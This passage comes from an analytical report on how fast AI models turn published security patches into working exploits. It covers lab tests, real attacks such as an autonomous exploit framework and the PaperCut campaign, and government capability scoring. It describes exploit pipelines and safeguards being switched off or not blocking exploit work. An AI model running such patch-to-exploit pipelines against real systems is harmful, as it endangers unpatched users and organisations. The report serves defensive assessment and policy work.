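A company that postponed all 14 low-rated patches would therefore have left open at least three flaws that a model could exploit within hours. The ratings may still help companies decide which patches to install first. If Mythos Preview exploited five higher-rated flaws and three lower-rated ones, it succeeded on 71% of the higher-rated group and 21% of the lower-rated group. But the study doesn't give the rating of each exploited flaw, so the split could also have been three higher-rated and five lower-rated. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's rating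 system is calibrated to human researchers and may need to change. That seems likely, although 21 flaws are too few to recalibrate it with.

### Exploits against the rollout of patches

The table compares Mythos Preview's times with how long the fixes take to reach users. Windows Autopatch is a Microsoft service that installs updates automatically across an organisation's machines.

| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
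|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first PoC | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to slowest exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |
| Rollout of the fix | Median of 19 days until release | 7 days to reach 90% of devices; forced restart on day 11 |

Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before the company ships them, so users cannot install them during those 19 days. Microsoft publishes its fixes as updates that users can install immediately. An organisation that installs an update the same day can be protected before most of the exploits in this study were finished, but few do. Axios notes that security teams often test updates first to avoid crashing their own systems, and that many fixes require downtime.

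Autopatch also installs updates faster than usual. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that, in a sample of enterprise devices, most still lacked an update two weeks after it came out.

These gaps are so wide that the model's exact speed hardly matters. If Mythos Preview had been ten times slower, its slowest Windows exploit would have taken about two and a half days and its slowest Firefox exploit about five. Both would still have been ready before most users had the fix. The margin for Firefox has since narrowed because Mozilla now releases its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. An attacker could use an exploit that takes 12 hours to build for most of that week, but one that takes five days only briefly.

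### What the times leave out

Each published time is the fastest of three attempts. If a model succeeded after two, six and ten hours, the published time would be two hours. For Firefox, the researchers added the fastest PoC time to the fastest exploit time. An attacker who can pay for three attempts at once would get similar results, but one who can afford only a single attempt would usually wait longer and fail more often. The totals also assume that separate copies of the model work on the flaws in parallel. Building eight Firefox exploits in 12 hours means the slowest took 12 hours, so one copy building them one after another would have taken much longer.

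The reported times cover only successful exploits. Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows ones, so more than half of each set has no time to report. "Hours" is therefore not the typical time for a patch, and an update that a company postpones won't necessarily have a working exploit the same day.

The measured times also exclude some preparation. Reconstructing the Windows code took about two hours for all the files together, which makes little difference. It matters more that the researchers had already picked out the security fixes, because an attacker watching Mozilla's source code would have to recognise them among all the ordinary changes.

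Neither set of exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would need more time to get past. The Windows exploits overcame the kernel's mitigations, but they are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Anthropic had also switched off its safeguards, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could have done.

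Other choices made the models look slower or weaker than they could be. The token limit ended some attempts that might have succeeded with more time, and Mythos Preview's results in ExploitGym kept improving well past two hours. The researchers gave the models only basic tools and withheld Mozilla's tests, which can show how to trigger a flaw. Real attackers often lack such tests too, as 70.2% of the patches in *PoCEvolve* contained no test files. Exploits also had to use the assigned flaw, as in ExploitGym.

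Mythos Preview failed to build exploits from 23 patches, but some of the flaws they fix may still be exploitable. In *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux kernel flaws on Android phones, the agent used up its budget without exploiting three flaws for which people had already published exploits.

Anthropic sells the model and benefits if people think it is powerful. This worries me less than it would if the grading relied on judgement, because a program checked whether each exploit worked and the company also reported the failures. The comparison with human speed is weaker because nobody timed human experts on the same 39 patches. Xiao and colleagues instead cite past cases, including the WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Those periods run until an actual attack, so they include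 much more than writing the exploit and can't show how many times faster the model is.

### Tests by other researchers

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test that Epoch AI ran in October, which avoided several of these limits. The test used GLM 5.3, a model that Z.ai released in August with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The target was the complete Firefox browser, and the goal was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loads and sends the file to the attacker.

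GLM 5.3 exploited all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until they ship, but that the model recognised them in the code and chose which flaws to use. Anthropic's researchers had done this sorting for their models. No provider's safeguards blocked any of GLM 5.3's work.

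This is good independent support for the claim that models can beat Firefox's release schedule, and the claim no longer depends on a restricted model. It doesn't amount to six separate confirmations, though, because the attacks on the most recent versions all used the same additional, unpublished vulnerability to get past the browser's defences. The patches therefore supplied only part of each of those exploit chains. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make future attacks harder. Reading a file is also a lesser goal than taking control of the machine.

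Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though Epoch AI spent about as much on them. Chrome's defences or the limits of this one model might explain why. Both browsers now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would help more than a faster schedule because it removes attackers' head start, but it is harder for open-source projects, whose developers normally work in public.

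The closest follow-up for compiled software is CyberBinGym, whose full set has 100 tasks based on past flaws in 53 open-source projects. The models received the old and new versions of each program without source code, debugging information or any description of the flaw. Finding the fix took work because, in the typical task, the two versions differed by about a thousand lines of source code across some 30 files.

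| Model | Flaw triggered (of 100) | Flaw exploited (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 triggered about the same share of flaws as Mythos Preview did on Windows (88% against 86%) but exploited only about half as large a share. GPT-5.6 had less information and worked on different software, so this doesn't show that it is the weaker model. Wijayadi and colleagues re-ran its 20 successful exploits with standard mitigations turned on, and two still worked. An exploit within hours is therefore far from certain for a typical compiled patch, even with a model newer than Mythos Preview.

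An attacker needs only one working exploit at a time, however, and can fail on many other flaws. Fixes for the Linux kernel take time to reach Android phones, which are built on it, so an exploit made from a published patch can keep working on those phones until the fix arrives. With the exploits in *Aftershock*, an attacker would have had at least one that worked on each of two Google phones throughout the period studied: August 2024 to October 2026 for the Pixel 9, and August 2025 to October 2026 for the Pixel 10.

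None of these later tests reused Anthropic's 39 patches, so they don't show how much faster newer models have become. Mythos 5.1's near-perfect score on Anthropic's older Firefox test suggests that it would build exploits from more of those patches, but that test counts successful exploits and doesn't measure how long they took.

### What an exploit costs

The published costs per exploit are fairly close together, considering how different the tests are.

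| Test | Model | What the exploit achieved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | Ran code in old software, mitigations off | About $260 |
| Epoch AI's Firefox test | GLM 5.3 | Read a file on a visitor's computer | About $1,000 |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | Ran code in Chrome's JavaScript engine | About $1,400 |
| Anthropic's Windows test | Mythos Preview | Took full control from an ordinary account | About $2,000 |

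These figures cover computation only. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, mostly on experiments and on building a realistic test environment, which comes to more than $16,000 for each of its six successes. An attacker would pay the set-up cost once and could then reuse the work, so the computation cost is a better guide to a long campaign and the total cost to a first attempt. The models worked alone, but in environments that experts had prepared, which also casts doubt on the claim by Xiao and colleagues that a lone operator now needs "no specialized expertise".

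They also write that such an operator could turn "a month's worth of patches" into exploits in an afternoon. Their test covered 21 Windows kernel flaws from two months, and the model exploited eight. Microsoft's monthly update in November fixed roughly 1,093 CVEs, according to myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026). If the $15,700 covered every attempt on the 21 flaws, each patch cost about $750 to try, and trying all 1,093 would cost around $820,000. Governments and large criminal groups could afford that, but a lone operator would have to choose and would probably start with the flaws that looked easiest. Others are already working on the same idea. Google has found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026).

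## Are attackers already using models to exploit vulnerabilities faster?

Some attackers are already using models to exploit vulnerabilities faster, but nobody knows how many, or how much time they save. In Anthropic's tests, a model turned published patches into working exploits within hours. There is much less evidence from real attacks, because investigators see only what attackers leave behind and usually have to infer what a model contributed.

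The clearest cases come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which draws on Mandiant's investigations, on attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models and on its own research. In May 2026 it reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had built with AI. In November it reported a system that attacked newly patched flaws by itself.

### The May zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned together to attack many organisations at once. One of their scripts exploited a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password.

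The analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped both find and exploit the flaw. They inferred this from the script's textbook layout, many explanatory comments and invented severity score.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the script, and the comments would look the same. The analysts also argue that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, in which the developer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes. It is therefore plausible that a model found the flaw, but human researchers find logic errors too.

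A flaw like this is also fairly easy to exploit once somebody has noticed it, because the attacker doesn't have to deal with the layout of memory or the mitigations that protect it. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether criminals can use models for the much harder work that ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure.

Google's analysts told the tool's maintainers about the flaw, and think this may have prevented the planned attack. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). SiliconANGLE calls this the first "confirmed" case of its kind, which is stronger than Google's own wording. The analysts don't think the criminals used Gemini, and Notebookcheck reports that they didn't use Claude Mythos Preview either, which would mean they used a less restricted model.

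### The November framework

Google's analysts first saw a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets in November, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). As recently as September, they had seen none. The analysts had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a framework that coordinates several AI agents. When a patch for a popular web application comes out, the framework compares the old code with the new, identifies the likely flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. It uses both frontier models and locally hosted models.

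The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had almost certainly broken into real systems. How much of this the framework did alone is less clear, because the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to hacked websites, which may account for some of the stolen data. Google's analysts nevertheless believe this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The analysts inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state.

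The victim data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Without that number, or a count of the patches on which the framework failed, nobody can compare the framework's performance with the laboratory results. The web applications it targeted are also generally easier to exploit than browsers or operating system kernels.

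Google's analysts expect attackers to keep using such frameworks. They suggest that patched flaws may suit attackers better than zero-days, because a patch limits how much material the model has to study. But frameworks that run without restraint leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect.

Other attackers have automated only parts of an intrusion. One used an open-source framework called CAIRN during a break-in at a US aerospace organisation. Another used a platform built on a similar tool, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia for vulnerabilities between late August and early October. Both attackers used AI agents, but neither case shows that a model built a new exploit.

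### The PaperCut attacks

The best evidence on speed concerns PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers. In late August 2026, attackers chained two zero-days in its servers. Riley reports that security researchers used models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. At one, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

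Investigators believe this campaign also relied on models to build its exploits. The researchers' success shows that models were capable of this, but a skilled person might also have built the exploits in four days.

Time-to-exploit figures record only the first attack on a flaw. Attackers were using the PaperCut flaws before disclosure, so their time-to-exploit was already negative, and later attacks could not change it. If models mainly help other attackers follow the first one sooner, organisations will have less time to patch even though the published averages stay the same.

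### How can anyone tell that a model wrote an exploit?

Exploits carry no record of who wrote them, and coding style is poor evidence. An attacker can delete telltale comments in seconds, and code that looks model-written may be a finished script that someone asked a model to tidy up. As more people write code with models, style will be even weaker evidence of who did the difficult part.

The company that runs a model can sometimes see what attackers ask it. Google's analysts observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. These prompts are much better evidence of intent and scale than the style of a script, though they don't show which exploits the group later used. A provider also can't see how attackers use other companies' models or models running on the attackers' own hardware.

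An exposed server such as the one in November can reveal much more. But investigators find such servers because somebody was careless, and more careful attackers may use AI differently.

CSO Online's *Google discovers weaponized zero-day exploits created with AI* (2026) describes AI-made zero-day exploits as "rare or difficult to confirm", and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told CyberScoop that the May case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, since attackers can so easily hide a model's involvement, but the lack of other confirmed cases is equally consistent with such exploits being rare.

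Counts of AI-written exploits can also be too high if they include exploits that don't work. After vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) applies the label "AI-assisted" to an exploit chain that a suspected China-linked attacker used to take full control of 25 servers. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports "signs of agentic AI use" in an attack on a European government body. Both break-ins were real, but these descriptions do not specify whether a model discovered the chain, wrote the code or just helped with a small part of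 it.

Even proof that a model wrote an exploit wouldn't show that it saved time, because nobody knows how long the same attackers would have taken without it. In a case that Google reported in September, attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. That is fast, but there is no similar attack by the same people without AI to compare it with. Such comparisons will become harder to find if Hultquist is right that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI" (ITPro).

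### What happened to the flaws that AI found

Garrity's study for VulnCheck avoids some of these problems by starting with vulnerabilities instead of attacks. He combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own record of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, for a total of 1,061 found with AI assistance. By the end of the study, which covered the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

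The exploitation rate for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%, so Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited. Attackers had exploited only one of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's Glasswing findings. CyberScoop (2026) took the results to mean that fears of AI-discovered flaws leading to more attacks were so far unfounded.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. Garrity got 1.4% by dividing all 495 newly exploited flaws, many of them years old, by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, which works out at about 35,000. Only about 200 of the new CVEs, or 0.6%, were exploited within 31 days of publication. Even if every newly exploited flaw less than a year old had been published in those six months, the rate would be just 1.0%.

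If most of the AI-found flaws were also new, attackers exploited them somewhat more often than other new flaws. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also reflect which software people search with AI models. The 14 include flaws in Windows and the Linux kernel, which interest attackers more than most software does.

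The comparison with human-found flaws is also imprecise, because Garrity's baseline covers all vulnerabilities, including those found by AI and any whose finders used a model without saying so.

More importantly, the study records how people found each flaw, not how attackers exploited it. If exploit_agent attacked a flaw that a human had discovered, that attack would not appear among the 14. The 1.3% is useful evidence that AI-assisted discovery has not so far given attackers a large supply of usable flaws, but it doesn't measure how often attackers themselves use models.

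### Why a low exploitation rate can coexist with faster attacks

VulnCheck's median time-to-exploit fell from 120 days to 80, mostly because very old flaws made up a smaller share of those counted. The fall is little evidence about AI-found flaws, which made up at most 14 of the 495 flaws used for the newer figure, too few to move the median much. Even if exploitation did get faster, the exploitation rate could still be low.

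Attackers don't need many exploits. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers exploited only 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025, and the PaperCut campaign reached hundreds of organisations through one piece of software. A model that helps criminals exploit the same few flaws sooner, or against more victims, could do a lot of damage without raising the share of flaws exploited.

The count of 14 may also grow, because evidence of exploitation arrives late and some AI-found flaws had been public only briefly when the study ended. Detection depends on who is looking, too. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's public list.

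Many attackers aren't limited mainly by skill. Software for running websites, such as WordPress and its add-ons, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws. Websites that use this software are numerous and easy to reach. A criminal who can get in through an outdated add-on or a stolen password has little reason to spend thousands of dollars on a kernel exploit. Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying attackers mostly still pursue "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Models may therefore increase the number of attacks well before they change the kinds of attacks criminals attempt.

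Garrity described the impact of AI as "real but modest" and thought that wider access to frontier models would, for now, help defenders more than attackers. That was a fair reading of data that ended in June, when access to the strongest models was still restricted. Google's later numbers are less reassuring. It counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to Otto. Chance would not normally double the count if each zero-day were independent, but attackers often chain them together, as they did with the two PaperCut flaws. Defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks, and the count doesn't show how many of the exploits involved AI.

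## How do government institutes score cyber capability?

Records of real attacks arrive late and rarely show what a model contributed. AISI and CAISI therefore test new models themselves, on dozens or hundreds of tasks, and condense the results into one number. AISI's number is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes reliably. CAISI's is a score on a scale of odds, similar to a chess rating. Both numbers make it easy to see how fast models are improving, but they can hide large differences between the skills they combine.

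### AISI's short tasks

AISI's number comes from a suite of short capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and 96 by July. Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped AISI build the harder tasks, which include writing exploits for memory errors, attacking encryption and working out what disguised malware does.

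AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The table shows a 70-task subset, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses to compare new models with older ones.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
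| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The levels aren't completely fixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year of experience.

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, according to The Decoder.

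That lead is probably too small to mean anything. The subset has eight expert tasks, and the full suite can have at most 26 more. If a model solved each task either every time or never, a score of 73% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points with eight tasks, or 8 points with 34. The real error is somewhat smaller, because models solve some tasks only some of the time and repeated runs average out part of that variation. Even so, a gap of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance, though the rise from zero to about 70% in a year is too large for chance to explain.

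Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation and is certain to have a solution, so a high score at the expert level doesn't mean a model can do an expert's job. AISI tests longer attacks separately, on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

### The 80% time horizon

Success rates stop being informative once models solve nearly every task at a given difficulty level. They also can't show how fast models are improving, because nobody knows how much harder an expert task is than a practitioner task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures difficulty in units of time instead.

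AISI gives every task a length, which is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI then runs a model on the whole suite and works out how the model's success rate changes with task length. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is its cyber time horizon. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that uses it for software engineering.

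Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed about four times in five on tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time, and it may still succeed at some longer tasks.

AISI's earlier work used a 50% threshold, which gives longer horizons. The stricter threshold is more useful for judging attacks with many steps. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps completes all five about a third of the time, compared with 3% of the time for a model with a 50% chance at each step.

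The human times are uncertain, since other experts might be faster or slower than the ones AISI timed. If every time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same, whereas if only the long tasks' times were too long, progress would look faster than it was. This is a real possibility because AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

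AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit understates what recent models can do, but it keeps their results comparable with those of older models. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the eight-month rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in one year (16 × 2^(12/8)) and about two hours in two years. At the 4.7-month rate, it would grow to about 94 minutes in one year (16 × 2^(12/4.7)) and about nine hours in two years.

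If both figures are right, the acceleration probably began before that winter, around late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). AISI could probably measure it only once it had tested enough of these newer models. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, whereas the chart in the *Trends Report* goes back to early 2023. The report also calls its eight-month figure an upper bound, so AISI already thought the true doubling time might be shorter.

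The second estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, according to AISI, so the horizon after a year would be between 84 and 122 minutes. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, but the similar figure makes it less likely that the trend is just a result of AISI's choice of tasks.

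Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI's tasks can't measure by how much. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. AISI can't find the task length at which a model starts to fail unless the model fails some tasks, and these two failed hardly any. For comparison, a horizon of 16 minutes that doubled every 4.7 months would take more than two years to reach 12 hours.

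AISI thought it was too early to tell whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump. It has since built harder cyber ranges in consultation with the NCSC, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The short tasks are still useful for testing weaker models, including most that anyone can download.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks, and not every model has taken every benchmark. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams where both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty are unknown. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how this works for AI models.

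Every model gets a capability score and every task gets a difficulty score. CAISI estimates all of these together from the record of which models solved which tasks. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two scores:

odds of success = 10^((capability − difficulty) / 400)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. A model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds, or 10 to 1, which is a 10 in 11 chance, or 91%. The same 400 points change the chance of success by very different amounts on easy and hard tasks.

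| Chance of success | Chance with 400 more points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

It is therefore hard to tell from a difference on this scale how much more dangerous one model is than another. With a gain of 400 points, a model could go from almost never completing an attack to still usually failing, or from failing half the time to nearly always succeeding.

The method also assumes that cyber capability is a single ability. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, but the scores in its report show where that assumption fails. The ExploitBench column gives the percentage of the test's sixteen capabilities that a model demonstrated across all 41 flaws. CTF-Archive, which CAISI developed, contains 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. The margins are standard errors.

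| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits and slightly behind it on the puzzles. If all the tasks within each benchmark were equally hard, GPT-5.5 would be about 116 points behind on exploits and 39 points ahead on the puzzles. The puzzle gap could be chance, but the exploit gap could not. A single score for each model averages over the two benchmarks, so the ExploitBench column is more useful to a government that is mainly worried about new exploits.

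However, the error margins for ExploitBench look too narrow. They match a calculation that treats the results for sixteen capabilities, on 41 flaws, in three attempts, as 1,968 independent trials. The results aren't independent, because a model that can't trigger a flaw can't exploit it either. The real uncertainty is surely larger, but not large enough to put Mythos Preview's lead in doubt.

CAISI also rewrote ExploitBench to run in its own testing software, so its 57% for Mythos Preview can't be compared with the 62% on the public leaderboard or the 74% in OpenAI's table.

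### The GLM-5.2 assessment

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. CAISI found it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published for other subjects. It tested the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched off.

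CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks. These refusals offer little protection because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove them.

### Kimi K3 and the problem of a single benchmark

A month later, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3. The two institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It didn't achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20. It also got further than GLM-5.2 on one simulated corporate network, but not as far as the leading American models.

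Kimi K3's position on CAISI's combined scale is much less certain than other models' because it is estimated from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

As a simplified example, suppose a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, each scored pass or fail. With 41 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its score extends about 110 points in each direction. With the 326 tasks in ExploitBench and CTF-Archive combined, it extends about 38 points. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so Kimi K3's actual interval will be different, but it would also narrow with more tasks.

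Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't fully solve the problem, because how models compare depends on which skill is tested. GPT-5.5 would look much weaker than Mythos Preview if judged only on ExploitBench, but about equal if judged only on the puzzles. Kimi K3 might be better or worse at other cyber skills than at exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a confidence interval calculated from one benchmark doesn't reflect that uncertainty. The finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier at building exploits is solid, but its overall cyber score is closer to an informed guess.

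GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report to 24% in the joint one, a larger change than the published margin suggests. The change is small compared with GLM-5.2's gap to the frontier, but it supports the view that the published margins are too narrow.

### How far open-weight models lag

Governments follow open-weight models closely because nobody can recall them. A developer can monitor how a closed model is used, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, but can do none of this once the weights are public. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone else has similar models without the safeguards.

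To measure the lag, AISI finds the earliest closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and compares their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was five months behind. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the results from the ranges because it has only a few of them.

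Epoch AI got a similar result from different tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM 5.3, scored about as well on Epoch's combined cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index consists mostly of exploit-building tests, so the longer lag may mean that open models are further behind at building exploits than at solving puzzles.

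In July, AISI warned that its estimate didn't show whether open models would catch up with the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, open models had largely caught up, at least on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model Moonshot released in October, with weights published in November, with Anthropic's strongest publicly announced model of June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held.

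That result may not extend to writing exploits. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If this worked, the model could be four or five months behind on network attacks and much further behind on exploits.

It isn't clear whether open models lag more in hacking than in other areas. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models overall in December, a shorter lag than AISI's range for cyber. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. The answer seems to depend on the model and the tests.

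A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast the frontier is moving. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a four-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times as long. If the frontier has sped up since April, the same lag now corresponds to a larger difference.

Open models can partly make up for this by being cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2's price advantage over Opus 4.6 was smaller, at $6.12 against $15.17.

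Four to seven months isn't much time for defenders. If open exposure halves about every five months, as Empirical Security found, a typical enterprise would still have 57% of it after four months and 38% after seven. Defenders who never had access to the closed model have even less time to prepare. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI's December post cited the NCSC's assessment that open models will probably have the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

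### What the institutes' access rests on

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but the institutes depend on developers to test closed ones, mainly because a meaningful test of capability requires a version with the safeguards switched off.

In the United States this access is voluntary. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. The institute, formerly CAISI, took its new name after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, 2026,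 *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

In October, US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing of frontier models, but their guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

AISI also relies on American developers for access to their models. Anthropic let it test Mythos Preview before release and later supplied a newer version, which did better on the ranges. But a developer's consent may not always be enough. According to Martin, the US government used export controls in June to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. AISI has published results for Mythos 5 since then, so the order evidently didn't end British testing.

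CAISI also has a political role. Its official tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems and representing American interests abroad, which is a reason to be cautious when it reports that Chinese models are behind. However, AISI and Epoch AI reached similar conclusions with their own tests.

### What stays unpublished

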